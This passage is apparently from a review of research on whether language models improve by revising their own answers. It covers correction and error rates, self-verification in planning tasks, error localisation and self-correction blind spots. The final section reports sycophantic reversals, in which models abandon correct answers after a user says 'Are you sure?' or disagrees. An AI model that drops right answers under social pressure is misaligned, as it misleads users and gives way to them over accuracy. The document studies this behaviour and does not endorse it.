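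The limit does not depend on the starting accuracy. Yang and colleagues tested this by planting first answers for Llama3-8B so that its starting accuracy ranged from 0% to 100% in steps of 20 percentage points, and all the runs converged on the same level. The runs that began at 100% fell to that level, so the paper's term for it, "upper bound", is accurate only for a model that starts below it.

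An oracle label sets e to zero, so the limit is then 100% for any c above zero, however small.

### The break-even line

One round raises accuracy when it repairs more than it spoils, so when (1 − A)c is greater than Ae. Rearranged:

c / e > A / (1 − A)

This holds exactly when A is below the limit. The right-hand side is 1 for a model with 50% accuracy, 3 at 75%, 19 at 95% and 99 at 99%. An accurate model has few wrong answers to correct, so it needs a much lower e for revision to improve its accuracy. Reitich points out that at 95%, no correction rate can make up for an e above 1/19, or about 5.3%, because c cannot exceed 100%.

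The next table applies the rule to five of the models that Yang and colleagues tested on GSM8K in 2024. To prompt a revision, they just asked the question again. The accuracies and rates are percentages from the paper, and the two ratios and the limit follow from the formulas above.

| Model | First answer (A) | c | e | c/e | A/(1 − A) | Limit | After one revision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
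| GLM4-9B | 64.9 | 19.0 | 12.1 | 1.6 | 1.8 | 61.1 | 63.7 |
| Llama3-8B | 71.0 | 44.9 | 8.3 | 5.4 | 2.4 | 84.4 | 78.1 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 81.3 | 33.8 | 4.4 | 7.7 | 4.3 | 88.5 | 84.0 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 93.6 | 23.9 | 3.2 | 7.5 | 14.6 | 88.2 | 92.1 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 95.7 | 7.5 | 0.1 | 75 | 22 | 98.7 | 95.9 |

GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 Turbo have almost the same ratio of c to e and almost the same limit, around 88%. GPT-3.5 Turbo starts below the limit and gains 2.7 points, while GPT-4 Turbo starts above it and loses 1.5. The difference is mostly due to where the models started, so these changes alone don't show that GPT-4 Turbo is worse at revising. Llama3-8B's rates raised its own accuracy by 7 points, but the same rates would have lowered GPT-4 Turbo's by nearly 5.

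Qwen2.5-72B corrects only 7.5% of its wrong answers, the lowest correction rate in the table, but its accuracy still rises slightly because it changes about one right answer in a thousand to a wrong one. Its forecast limit of 98.7% means little in practice because c and e are so small that each round closes less than a tenth of the remaining distance. The limit is also sensitive to rounding, since the true e could be between 0.05% and 0.15%.

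### Two worked examples

*When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* gives both flows for each of its reasoning tests as percentages of all questions. The two rates are the wrong-to-right flow divided by the share of answers that were wrong at the start, and the right-to-wrong flow divided by the share that were right.

On the multiple-choice questions from BBEH, 35% of Claude Haiku 4.5's first answers were right. Revision repaired 12.75 points' worth of answers and spoiled 13.25:

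- c = 12.75 / 65 = 19.6%
- e = 13.25 / 35 = 37.9%
- limit = 19.6 / (19.6 + 37.9) = 34.1%

The model started just above its limit and ended at 34.5%. The ratio c/e is 0.52, slightly below the 0.54 needed to break even. The net loss of half a point could easily be chance, but revision changed 26% of the answers from correct to incorrect or the reverse. At these rates, further rounds would also change many answers while leaving accuracy about the same.

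Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite started at 42%, with 15.5 points repaired and 9.75 spoiled:

- c = 15.5 / 58 = 26.7%
- e = 9.75 / 42 = 23.2%
- limit = 26.7 / (26.7 + 23.2) = 53.5%

Here c/e is 1.15 and break-even is 0.72. Accuracy rose to 47.75% in one round, even though the model changed nearly a quarter of its right answers to wrong ones. The convergence factor is almost exactly one half, so the formula predicts 50.6% after a second round and 52.1% after a third. The experiment had only one round, so nobody has checked these predictions.

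These numbers depend on the circumstances of the revision as well as on the two models. On Boolean satisfiability, Claude Haiku 4.5 spoiled none of its right answers and corrected about 73% of its wrong ones. Reitich shows the same dependence by giving one model another's worked solution before it answers again. When Llama 3.2 saw Mistral's solutions to a set of arithmetic problems, it corrected 32 of 81 wrong answers and spoiled 114 of 419 right ones, and its accuracy fell from 83.8% to 67.4%. With the roles reversed, Mistral corrected 263 of 327 wrong answers and spoiled 10 of 173 right ones, and its accuracy rose from 34.6% to 85.2%.

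### Comparison with starting afresh

The break-even line also has a simple interpretation. Suppose that a model ignores its first answer and solves the problem again from scratch. If all questions are equally hard, it is right with probability A whatever it answered before, so c = A and e = 1 − A. The ratio c/e is then exactly A/(1 − A). Such a model changes many answers and gains nothing on average. (When questions differ in difficulty, the two rates shift but the average gain is still zero.)

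The two rates help interpret the results on Humanity's Last Exam, where Claude Haiku 4.5's accuracy rose from 11% to 13.5% after revision. Its c was 12% and its e was 77%, compared with the 11% and 89% expected if it had answered afresh. The revised answers therefore depended only weakly on whether the first ones were right. Judged by accuracy alone, the 2.5-point gain looks like a better result than the half-point loss on BBEH.

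### How far a prompt can move the rates

Since a lower e is so valuable to an accurate model, an obvious remedy is to tell the model to be more careful about changing its answers. Yang and colleagues (2024) tested two prompts on Llama3-8B, one that stressed confidence in correct answers and another that encouraged the model to find errors. On GSM8K, the confidence prompt lowered e from 8.3% to 6.5% but also lowered c from 44.9% to 32.9%. The critical prompt raised c by only 3 points, to 47.9%, and raised e to 22.3%.

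With the same 71% starting accuracy, these rates give 78.1% after the neutral request, 75.9% after the confidence prompt and 69.1% after the critical one, so the wording of the request can turn a gain into a loss. Across GSM8K and two other question sets, the critical prompt raised c by an average of 19 points and e by 23. Worked examples in the prompt produced a similar trade-off. When more of them showed a model keeping a right answer, the model changed fewer of its answers, including wrong ones. Yang and colleagues suggest that differences in prompts explain part of the dispute about whether self-correction works, which seems right given how much the rates changed.

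In *Self-Correction as Feedback Control* (April 2026), Liu and Meng found a prompt that did better. They measured both rates for seven models on GSM8K, MATH and StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions that take several steps of reasoning. OpenAI's o3-mini gained 3.4 points, Claude Opus 4.6 gained 0.6, and o4-mini stayed level. All three had an e below 0.5%. The other four models, including GPT-5, had an e above 0.5% and became less accurate.

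They then gave GPT-4o-mini a "verify-first" prompt, which told it to check its answer before revising it. Its e fell from 2% to zero, and a loss of 6.2 points became a gain of 0.2. With an e of 2%, one round can lose at most 2 points, so the original loss must have built up over several rounds. The prompt made almost no difference to models whose e was already below 0.5%. In GPT-4o-mini, it removed the introduced errors and the loss together, which is good evidence that the errors caused the loss. But it hardly improved the model's answers. Liu and Meng conclude that real gains need a higher c, which probably requires training.

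Liu and Meng's 0.5% boundary is unlikely to be general. Revision breaks even when e equals c(1 − A)/A, so the limit depends on the accuracy A and the correction rate c. For a model that starts at 95% and repairs a tenth of its errors, the limit is 0.53%, very close to their boundary. Strong models therefore need a near-zero e on questions they mostly answer correctly. But Llama3-8B gained 7 points on GSM8K with an e of 8.3%, and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite gained almost 6 on BBEH with an e of 23%.

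### Whether the rates stay constant

The forecast for many rounds depends on c and e staying constant. Yang and colleagues argue that they do because the model in their loop sees only the question and its latest answer, so the prompt doesn't indicate which round it is. They checked the rates over successive rounds for Llama3-8B and found them nearly constant. They also ran five rounds with eight models on a range of question sets and report that accuracy closely followed curves calculated from a single round.

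The argument works reasonably well for one question, but it doesn't carry over to a whole set. Suppose that e is zero and 100 answers are wrong. Half are to easy questions, where each round has an 80% chance of repairing the answer, and half are to questions the model can never get right. The first round repairs 40 answers, so c is 40%. That leaves 10 easy questions and 50 impossible ones, and the second round repairs 8 of the 60, or 13%. In the third round c is about 3%. The chance of repairing any given answer hasn't changed, but c falls because fewer of the remaining wrong answers are to easy questions. If c had stayed at 40%, three rounds would have repaired 78 answers, but they repair just under 50. The same sorting can lower e, since the right answers that a model abandons most readily tend to go first.

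*Rapid Fixes, Gradual Failures*, a study of iterative program repair from the 2026 ICML machine-learning conference, reports a similar pattern in real programs. GPT-4, GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 each wrote several programs for the same task and then tried to repair the ones that failed. A failing program was 36 times more likely to recover if at least one of the other first attempts at the task had passed. Repair seldom worked when every first attempt had failed. A single correction rate for all tasks cannot account for such a large difference between them.

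The study also found that 53% of the total gain in the share of tests passed came at the first repair attempt. On its own, this is weak evidence against a constant rate, because a constant c of about 53% would produce the same early gain. *Is Three the Magic Number?* (2026) followed several repair tools over ten steps and found that completion rates rose steeply and then flattened. This is also weak evidence against a constant rate, because a constant c always gives a curve of that shape.

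About 38% of the programs that never recovered came back as the same wrong program for ten attempts. For those programs, c was effectively zero, however high the average was in the first round. When the prompt included the full history of earlier attempts, that share rose to about 49%. Including the history didn't improve the overall recovery rate, and it lowered the rate on competition-level problems by 7.5 points.

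These results concern failing programs, so they test only c, not e. Wang-Lin, Isopoussu and Mahon (2026) measured both rates in *If It's Not Buggy, Don't Fix It* by having two small models repeatedly fix 800 coding contest submissions, some of them correct. The models got no test results and saw only the current version of the code. Whether that version was correct did not fully determine the rates. When Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite made one edit at a time, its c was 6.2% in runs that began with a correct program and 2.3% in runs that began with an incorrect one. A program that worked until a recent edit is probably closer to working than one that never did.

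With e at 29.3% and 26.1% in the same runs, the formula gives limits of about 17% and 8%, even though it also implies that the starting point shouldn't matter. The effect reversed when the model rewrote the whole file each time, with c at 4.0% after a correct start and 10.1% after an incorrect one. Some runs cycled endlessly, with the model making a change, undoing it and making it again. In some of these, the program alternated between working and failing.

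Revision may also be more likely to spoil newly repaired answers than answers that were right from the start. *BiVerify* (2026) presents a correction method for mathematics that checks solutions backwards and forwards, and raises accuracy from 45.6% to 65.7%. The method repaired 288 wrong answers during revision, but 27 of them (9.4%) were wrong again at the end. Based on the paper's totals, roughly 540 answers were right initially, and the method spoiled 22 of these, about 4%. Using a single e for all right answers would hide this difference.

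In other work, e has varied less. *Does Fixing Break Security?* (2026) tracked how often a repair step made configuration code for computer infrastructure less secure. The rate rose from 22.8% in the first step to 26.6% in the second and 29.5% in the third, then fell to 20.8% by the fifth. Runs with many such setbacks tended to end by the third round, so the later fall may partly reflect which runs were left. When the loop undid a setback, it usually did so in the next step, which again suggests that recently broken code is easier to repair.

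If the rates are constant and c + e is below 1, accuracy moves steadily towards the limit and never reverses direction. In Rahmani and colleagues' experiments with open-ended answers, however, accuracy could rise and then decline, because early changes often replaced wrong answers with right ones and later changes increasingly did the reverse. Their prompts included all the earlier answers, so Yang and colleagues' reason for expecting constant rates does not apply. In *CyberCorrect*, Wu, Liu and Shu (2026) also report a reversal, with accuracy under Self-Refine dipping in the second round and then recovering.

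Measuring the rates separately for different kinds of question can improve the forecast. Reitich did this with arithmetic problems of five levels of complexity. When the test set had the same mix of levels as the data used to measure the rates, a single pair of rates predicted accuracy with an average error of 0.8 points. When the test set contained only one level, the average error was 7.1 points, and using separate rates for each level reduced it to 3.8. Repeated revision similarly changes the mix, because the harder questions remain among the wrong answers.

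Reitich also tested whether rates from two successive steps combine. Mistral answered again after seeing a worked solution, and then a Qwen model checked the result and fixed it if necessary. Multiplying pooled rates for the two steps gave a final accuracy that was off by 12 points on pairs of linear equations and by 11 on the most complex arithmetic. Using separate rates for each group cut these errors to about 2 and 6 points. This is a harder test than repeating one request because the steps used different models and prompts. Still, it shows that rates which describe each step well can give a poor forecast for the whole sequence.

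### Detection and repair within each rate

Both rates combine two events: the model decides that an answer needs changing, and then it writes a new one. *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs* (2026) measures the decision with two numbers. Recall is the share of wrong answers that the model flags for correction, and specificity is the share of right answers that it leaves alone. If the model rewrites only what it flags, then:

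- c = recall × the chance that rewriting a flagged wrong answer makes it right
- e = (1 − specificity) × the chance that rewriting a flagged right answer makes it wrong

A model with 90% accuracy might flag 60% of its wrong answers and 10% of its right ones. If half of its rewrites are correct in each case, it fixes 30% of its wrong answers (c) and spoils 5% of its right ones (e). The ratio of c to e is then 6, but at 90% accuracy the model needs a ratio above 9 to improve. Revision therefore lowers its accuracy to 88.5%, even though it is six times as likely to flag a wrong answer as a right one.

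## Detecting one's own errors

To correct a wrong answer deliberately, a model has to notice that something is wrong, find the mistake and replace it with something better. It can succeed at one of these steps and fail at another. GPT-3.5, for example, blamed the wrong figure but still reached the right cost for the gift bags. Accuracy before and after revision can't show which step failed, so several researchers have tested the steps separately.

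### Locating the first mistake

Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues (2023) gave early evidence that finding the mistake is the hard part, in *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them*. They collected 2,186 step-by-step solutions that Google's PaLM 2 had written for five kinds of puzzle, and labelled the first mistaken step in each. In one solution, which sorted four words alphabetically, the fourth step left out "hypochlorite". People find such mistakes easily. For four of the five kinds of puzzle, at least three annotators without special expertise checked each solution, and they agreed almost perfectly.

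Tyen and colleagues asked five models to name the step with the first mistake in a solution, or state that there was none. GPT-4 did best, but it was right about only 52.9% of the solutions. Its accuracy also depended heavily on the puzzle. When it reasoned at length about every step, it scored 90.7% on tracking shuffled objects but 10.3% on logical deduction. The researchers suggest that each extra check gives a model another chance to find fault with a correct step. Models were indeed less accurate on solutions without mistakes when the prompts were more elaborate.

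However, GPT-4 was looking for PaLM 2's mistakes. Only PaLM 2 checked its own work, and it scored 24.7% at best. It may just have been a weaker checker, so its low score doesn't show that a model's own mistakes are harder for it to find.

To test repair separately, the researchers cut each solution off just before its first mistake and had PaLM 2 write a different step and continue from there. This corrected between 18% and 44% of the wrong answers, depending on the puzzle, while restarting from a random step corrected between 5% and 22%. On each puzzle, restarting at the true location was 1.7 to 3.5 times as likely to succeed as restarting at a random step, which supports the view that finding mistakes is a bottleneck. But more than half of the wrong answers on every puzzle stayed wrong even with the exact location, so it isn't the only bottleneck.

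Knowing where a mistake is can also lead a model to spoil a correct answer, because a solution can contain a mistake and still end with the right answer. For shuffled objects, Tyen and colleagues calculate that their method would raise accuracy from 50% to 68.6%, but would lower it from 99% to 92.8%. The 92.8% figure is rough because it is based on three spoiled answers out of 45.

Mistakes are hard to locate partly because they spread to later steps. *The Error You See Is Not the Error You Made* (2026) points out that the first visible failure may come well after the step that caused it. A checker that stops at the visible failure treats the earlier steps as correct, including the one with the original mistake.

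Models seem to locate their own errors better when their reasoning is divided into clear steps. *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs* compares ordinary reasoning with reasoning that a model writes one complete step at a time. Eight models with 3 to 120 billion parameters looked for the first mistake in their own wrong solutions, then restarted from just before it. With separate steps, 60–80% of the restarts began from text free of mistakes, compared with 30–45% for ordinary reasoning, where the models tended to place the first mistake too late. Restarts from text free of mistakes were two to four times as likely to reach the right answer.

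These percentages depend on an uncertain reference. Three stronger models chose the "true" first mistake, and all three agreed only 51% of the time. A restart from too early in the solution also counts as clean, so a model that always pointed to the first step would get a perfect score. The researchers checked for this and found that the larger models' choices clustered around the reference step.

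In those tests, the models worked only on answers known to be wrong. When they also had to judge whether an answer was wrong, they flagged 68% of the wrong answers and left 67% of the right ones alone. Their revisions then made 10.9% of the right answers wrong and corrected only 6.2% of the wrong ones. When the models judged each answer nine times and revised it only if they called it wrong every time, they still made 6.0% of the right answers wrong and corrected 3.5% of the wrong ones.

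Sometimes a model judged its solution wrong but couldn't find a faulty step. This was a useful warning, because in runs that ended this way, the revision loop had turned 51% of the initially correct answers into wrong ones. The researchers made the system return to its first answer in these cases, and also whenever it ran out of rounds. With this rule, the loop corrected more answers than it made wrong.

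### GPT-4 as its own checker

*On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models* examines what happens when a model's unreliable verdicts on its own answers determine whether it keeps revising. GPT-4 proposed a solution and judged it in a separate call. It then either stopped or tried again with all its earlier attempts and critiques in the prompt, for up to 15 rounds. The study used 100 problems from each of four tasks in which a program can check any answer exactly.

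Two of the tasks were the Game of 24 and graph colouring, which means colouring the points of a network so that no two connected points match. The others were planning tasks. In Blocksworld, a hand has to rearrange stacks of blocks, and each action has preconditions. For instance, the hand can pick up a block only if nothing is on top of it. Mystery Blocksworld has the same rules but replaces the names of actions and conditions with unrelated words.

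The table shows the percentage of problems solved. In the last five columns, a program controlled when GPT-4 stopped. GPT-4 either received feedback that its attempt was wrong, with or without details, or answered the original question again without feedback.

| Task | One answer | Self-critique | "Wrong" only | First error | All errors | 15 fresh answers | 25 fresh answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
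| Game of 24 | 5 | 3 | 36 | 38 | – | 28 | 42 |
| Graph colouring | 16 | 2 | 38 | 37 | 34 | 40 | 44 |
| Blocksworld | 40 | 55 | 60 | 87 | 83 | 68 | 72 |
| Mystery Blocksworld | 4 | 0 | 10 | 8 | 6 | 9 | 14 |

Self-critique lowered the score in three tasks, though on the Game of 24 the loss was only two problems. It raised the score in Blocksworld by 15 points. A separate test of GPT-4's verdicts helps to explain the difference:

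| Task | Right answers rejected | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Game of 24 | 213 of 1,029 (20.7%) | 320 of 3,071 (10.4%) |
| Graph colouring | 113 of 118 (95.8%) | 25 of 382 (6.5%) |
| Blocksworld | 24 of 155 (15.5%) | 64 of 345 (18.6%) |
| Mystery Blocksworld | 100 of 103 (97.1%) | 2 of 397 (0.5%) |

When GPT-4 checked graph colourings, its verdicts were right 72.4% of the time, whereas rejecting every colouring would have been right 76.4% of the time. GPT-4 accepted a slightly larger share of the wrong colourings than of the right ones, so its approval was no evidence that a colouring was right.

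Because of these rejections, the loop discarded nearly every right colouring it produced. That alone doesn't explain the fall from 16% to 2%. If GPT-4's last colouring had been as good as its first, about 16% of the final answers would still have been right, so the later attempts must have been worse than fresh ones. The critiques in the prompt are a likely cause, since they often described connections that weren't in the network and misstated the colours of points.

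The problem was different in the Game of 24, where GPT-4's verdicts were fairly informative but right answers were rare. If 5% of proposals are right, a checker with GPT-4's error rates will accept about five wrong answers for every two right ones. GPT-4 also sometimes contradicted its own arithmetic. It calculated 24 for 81.6% of the expressions that do equal 24, but approved only 79.1% of them.

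In Blocksworld, GPT-4 accepted most right plans and rejected most wrong ones, which makes the gain plausible. (The errors in the paper's table for this task imply that 82.4% of verdicts were right, but the paper gives 71.8%.) Even so, GPT-4 approved many wrong plans. Valmeekam, Marquez and Kambhampati (2023), in *Can Large Language Models Really Improve by Self-critiquing Their Own Plans?*, had reported the same rise from 40% to 55%. They found that 45 of the loop's final plans were invalid, and that GPT-4 had approved 38 of these.

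That is 84%, far above the 18.6% in the table, but the loop itself could produce much of the difference. It stops as soon as GPT-4 approves a plan, so a single wrong approval ends the run with a bad plan. If GPT-4 wrongly approves 18.6% of bad plans and its checks are independent, it has an 87% chance of approving at least one of ten bad plans. More rounds therefore increase the chance that a weak checker will approve a bad plan on problems that the model can't solve.

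### How much the critique adds

When a program checked the answers, results improved on every task. The program's feedback was always accurate, but its content made little difference in three of the four tasks. On graph colouring, GPT-4 solved 38% of problems when the feedback was only that the attempt was wrong, 37% when it also included the first error, and 34% when it included every error. With 100 problems per task, differences of this size could easily be due to chance.

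GPT-4 did about as well when it generated fresh answers without seeing its earlier attempts or any feedback, and the program stopped once an answer was right. With 25 answers, this method beat every kind of feedback on three tasks. Comparing 25 answers with 15 rounds of feedback is reasonable because the prompts in the feedback loop grow with every attempt, so each later round takes more compute. The researchers conclude that most of the gain came from having enough guesses and a reliable way to recognise a right one.

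A majority vote over 15 answers supports this explanation. It scored 6%, 14%, 42% and 4% on the four tasks, almost the same as a single answer. GPT-4 produced right answers, but they were seldom the most common, so the vote couldn't pick them out as the program could.

Blocksworld is an exception to the general conclusion that detailed feedback adds little. Naming the first error raised the score from 60% to 87%, compared with 72% from 25 fresh answers. Valmeekam and colleagues found a smaller gain on 50 problems, from 74% when the model was told only that its answer was wrong to 86% when it was told the first error. It may help that the feedback names a specific action and the condition it violates, in words whose ordinary meaning fits the task. In Mystery Blocksworld, equivalent feedback came in scrambled vocabulary and didn't help.

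### Checking a plan one action at a time

Two years later, Bohnet, Kamienny and colleagues at Google DeepMind got much better results without an outside checker in *Enhancing LLM Planning Capabilities through Intrinsic Self-Critique* (2025). They used models from October 2024, mainly Gemini 1.5 Pro. The model wrote a plan, judged it, and tried again with its earlier plans and critiques in the prompt, for up to ten rounds. The loop was similar to the one in the GPT-4 experiments, but the critique prompt was far more specific. For each action, the model had to look up the preconditions, check whether they held, and write out the state of the world after the action.

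The table shows the percentage of problems that Gemini 1.5 Pro solved. In the last column, a program took over the checking.

| Task | No critique | Self-critique | Program as checker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld, 3–5 blocks | 49.8 | 85.5 | 91.5 |
| Blocksworld, 3–7 blocks | 57.2 | 79.5 | 92.7 |
| Mystery Blocksworld | 22.3 | 35.2 | 37.3 |
| Logistics | 60.7 | 93.2 | 95.0 |
| Logistics, hard | 18.9 | 32.8 | 38.8 |
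| Mini-Grid | 57.7 | 75.2 | 79.8 |
| Mini-Grid, hard | 39.7 | 43.5 | 52.3 |

Logistics involves delivering packages by truck and plane, and Mini-Grid involves moving a robot through rooms with keys. With a majority vote over five critiques of each plan, Gemini's score on the smaller Blocksworld problems rose further, to 89.3%. On the same problems, Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose from 68.0% to 89.5% and GPT-4o from 42.8% to 64.2%. The much smaller Gemma 2 27B improved modestly on Logistics and not at all on Blocksworld.

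Bohnet and colleagues then removed parts of the critique prompt and tested the results on 1,000 Blocksworld problems. Gemini's first plans were right about 56% of the time, and the full prompt raised accuracy to 79.5%. Removing the formal rules of the domain lowered it to 74.4%, and also removing the three-part procedure lowered it to 64.0%. When the prompt only asked the model to verify the plan by reasoning about it, accuracy was 57.5%, hardly better than with no critique. The number of model calls also fell, from about 6,100 to 3,400, which means Gemini approved its plans sooner.

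This experiment largely reconciles the two sets of results. Gemini 1.5 Pro gained almost nothing from self-critique when the prompt vaguely asked it to check the plan, but it became a fairly good checker when given an explicit procedure. The procedure suits planning problems because they define exactly what makes each action legal.

The procedure can't be credited with the whole improvement over GPT-4's results, because the experiments differed in other ways. Bohnet and colleagues used newer models, put 16 worked examples in their planning prompts where Valmeekam and colleagues had used one, and stated the problems in a formal planning language instead of ordinary English. They also tested only planning, so their work doesn't show whether an equally explicit procedure would have helped with graph colouring.

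The main results don't include a comparison with plain resampling. That matters less here than in an experiment with an outside checker, because without one, resampling still needs a way to choose among the samples. Majority voting, the obvious method, raised GPT-4's score by only two points on Blocksworld, where many different plans can be correct. Gemini's gain of more than 35 points is therefore good evidence that it could tell many valid plans from invalid ones.

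Most of the remaining errors were invalid plans that Gemini had approved. It very rarely rejected a valid one. On graph colouring, GPT-4 had mostly done the opposite and rejected valid colourings, so a prompt designer could not correct for the same bias in every task.

### Noticing an error and repairing it

A model that notices more of its errors should presumably correct more of them. *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (Li, 2026) tested this with three models on 500 of the more complex GSM8K problems. Li collected each model's wrong answers and used separate prompts to ask whether the solution was correct, to request a correction, and to request a correction after giving a hint about which step was wrong. The model itself generated the hints.

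| Model | First answers right | Errors | Noticed | Corrected | Corrected with hint |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Chat | 94.0% | 30 | 17 (56.7%) | 5 (16.7%) | 8 (26.7%) |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 66.4% | 168 | 137 (81.5%) | 45 (26.8%) | 26 (15.5%) |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 70.4% | 148 | 15 (10.1%) | 43 (29.1%) | 19 (12.8%) |

Claude 3 Haiku identified its errors one-eighth as often as GPT-3.5 did, but corrected slightly more of them. It had not called at least 28 of the 43 answers it corrected wrong. It probably solved many of these problems again without identifying a mistake.

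Li tested error detection only on wrong answers, so a model that called every solution incorrect would score 100%. GPT-3.5 may have scored high because it was good at spotting mistakes, or just because it tended to call answers incorrect. Claude 3 Haiku may have scored low because it tended to call them correct. We can't distinguish these explanations without running the same test on right answers.

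Li emphasises a different result, that the most accurate model, DeepSeek, corrected the smallest share of its errors (16.7%). The paper calls this the accuracy-correction paradox. But DeepSeek answered 94% of the 500 questions correctly, so it made only 30 errors and corrected five of them. The 95% confidence interval for its correction rate runs from 6% to 35%, which includes the rates of both other models.

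To explain the paradox, Li proposes that stronger models make "deeper" errors, such as misreading the problem, while weaker models make calculation errors that are easier to fix. This is reasonable, and calculation errors accounted for 62% of GPT-3.5's mistakes but only 22% of DeepSeek's. However, the models classified their own errors, and the percentages for DeepSeek don't correspond to whole numbers of errors out of 30, so they must describe only some of the 30.

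The hints substantially lowered the number of corrections for GPT-3.5 and Claude 3 Haiku. Li states in the abstract that they hurt all the models, but DeepSeek went from five corrections to eight, a difference too small to mean much. Tyen and colleagues had found that giving the true location of a mistake helps, so the obvious explanation is that the models' own hints often pointed to the wrong step, though Li didn't measure how accurate they were. The methods also differed in that PaLM 2 continued from a solution cut off before the mistake, while Li's models still had the whole faulty solution as input.

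A larger experiment separates noticing errors from repairing them more cleanly, because it includes right answers. In *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors*, Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026) gave 7,227 trivia questions to Gemma 3 27B. The model answered without showing any reasoning, judged whether its answer was correct, and then answered again. It judged 98% of its right answers to be correct, but also 68% of its wrong ones.

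Gemma's verdict on an answer strongly affected whether it changed that answer. It changed 97% of the wrong answers it had rejected and 27% of those it had approved. But when it changed a wrong answer, the new one was right only about a third of the time, whether it had rejected or approved the original.

Accuracy rose from 75.5% to 79.2%. Better detection could have raised it further. If Gemma had changed every wrong answer and a third of those changes had succeeded, accuracy would have reached about 84%. That would have more than doubled the gain but left most of the errors in place, because the model often didn't know the right answer.

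Gemma's internal activity contained more information than its replies. Kumaran and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the numbers the network computes just after it finishes an answer, before any request to check it. Among wrong answers, the classifier was much better than Gemma's stated confidence at predicting which ones Gemma would reject. It was also modestly better than chance at predicting which changed answers would turn out right, which neither Gemma's stated confidence nor its verdict could do.

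Cetoli (2026), in *Sleight of Word Benchmark*, reports a similar gap. While 19 open-weight models answered simple questions, a program replaced every "the" in their output with an unrelated word, such as "scarf". All 19 models' predictions became less certain after the swaps, but the share of replies that remarked on the odd word ranged from 1% to 46%, and model size didn't predict it. Most replies became incoherent or fixated on the word. The program kept altering the text as the models tried to comment on it, so the test probably understates how often they would report an ordinary slip.

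### The same error in someone else's message

A model that fails to correct its own error may lack the knowledge to do so, or it may have the knowledge and not use it. *Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) separates these possibilities by placing the same error in two positions. The faulty text is either the beginning of the model's own reply, which the model then continues, or part of the user's message, to which the model writes a new reply.

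When the user supplied 3 as the answer to "What is 1 + 1?", the model explained that it was incorrect and gave the right answer. The model ended its turn without comment when the same wrong answer was already in its own reply.

The benchmark has three sets of problems. One contains trivial questions with obviously wrong answers, another contains GSM8K solutions with inserted mistakes, and the third contains mistakes that language models had really made in mathematics. Tsui defines the "blind spot" as a relative gap:

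blind spot = 1 − (accuracy with the error in the model's reply / accuracy with the error in the user's message)

A model's blind spot is the relative drop in its accuracy when the error is its own rather than the user's, so a drop from 80% to 28% is a blind spot of 65%. The average was 64.5% across 14 open-weight models without built-in reasoning. It was 41.4% for Claude Sonnet 4, one of the few closed models on which the test could be run. Reasoning models had a small blind spot or a negative one, which means they were more accurate when the error was their own.

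Adding the word "Wait" after the faulty text, with no further instructions, reduced the blind spot by 89.3% on average. With its reasoning mode switched off, Qwen3-14B's accuracy rose from 11.7% to 86.8%, about the same as with reasoning switched on. "But" and "However" also helped, though less. The models evidently had the knowledge to correct many of these errors but didn't use it until prompted to continue.

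Tsui traces this to the example conversations that developers use to train chat models, which hardly ever show a reply correcting itself partway through. The position of the error also affects both whose error it seems to be and whether the model needs to write more, because a user's message calls for a new reply, while a model can stop if its own reply already looks complete. Tsui acknowledges that the design can't separate the two effects.

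Part of the gap depends on how the model internally represents text in its own reply and text in a user's message. In two small models, Tsui measured the average difference in internal activity between the two. Shifting the activity towards the pattern for a user's message made the models correct more of the errors in their own replies. The word "Wait" produced almost none of this shift, so it must work in some other way.

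Every problem in the benchmark contains an error, so the experiment can't show how often "Wait" would lead a model to give up a right answer.

Tsui also had to insert most of the errors, rather than use the model's own, to keep the two versions identical. In a separate test, Tsui put errors that models had made and left uncorrected into a user's message, and the models caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of them. This is a lower bound on how many of the errors they could have corrected, but it is far lower than 64.5%.

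Presenting a model's work as someone else's may often achieve little. In a small experiment with planted errors, *Cross-Context Review* (Song, 2026) found that Claude Opus 4.6 was not reliably better at catching them in a fresh session than in a single review in the original session.

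## Abandoning correct answers when asked to reconsider

A model can also give up a right answer without finding any fault in it, perhaps just because it was asked to review it. People seldom ask "Are you sure?" about an answer they are happy with, so a model that learned from human conversations may treat the question as a sign that the answer needs correcting. A self-refinement loop sends the same request after every answer, so the request doesn't indicate whether the answer is wrong, but the model usually has no way to detect this. The implied hint of an error may have contributed to GPT-3.5's sharp drop in accuracy on CommonSenseQA.

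A *sycophantic reversal* is a change of answer that a model makes because someone expressed doubt or disagreement, without new evidence. Other reversals look the same from outside. The model might have been guessing in the first place, or it might have worked through the problem again and reached a different result. What the user says also matters a great deal. Suppose a model has correctly named Canberra as the capital of Australia. Experiments have followed up in four ways:

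- a neutral re-ask, such as "Again, briefly"
- an empty challenge, which expresses doubt but offers no alternative, such as "Are you sure?"
- a challenge that names another answer, such as "I think it's Sydney"
- a challenge with an argument for the other answer

### The FlipFlop experiment

*Are You Sure?* (Laban, Murakhovs'ka and colleagues, 2023) reported an early large test called the FlipFlop experiment. Ten models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, did seven classification tasks, such as answering science questions and spotting logical fallacies. A simulated user then challenged every answer, using one of five wordings. Over 67,640 conversations, the models changed 46% of their answers on average. All ten became less accurate, with an average drop of 17 percentage points.

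When users asked "Are you sure?", models changed their answers in 27% of conversations and accuracy fell by 8 points, compared with 57% and 23 points when users said "I don't think so, are you sure?" Laban and colleagues also tried giving the user some authority and concluded that this was effective. But models changed their answers less often when the user claimed a doctorate in linguistics before making the stronger challenge (47%) than when the user claimed no credentials (57%), so the open disagreement probably had more effect than the credentials.

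Every model was more likely to change a wrong answer than a right one. GPT-4 changed 30% of its wrong answers and 10% of its right ones. But about 88% of its first answers were right, so at these rates it abandoned about nine right answers per hundred questions and corrected at most three or four wrong ones.

The experiment had no neutral re-ask, so it can't show how many answers would have changed if the user had simply asked again.

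### Wavering inside the model

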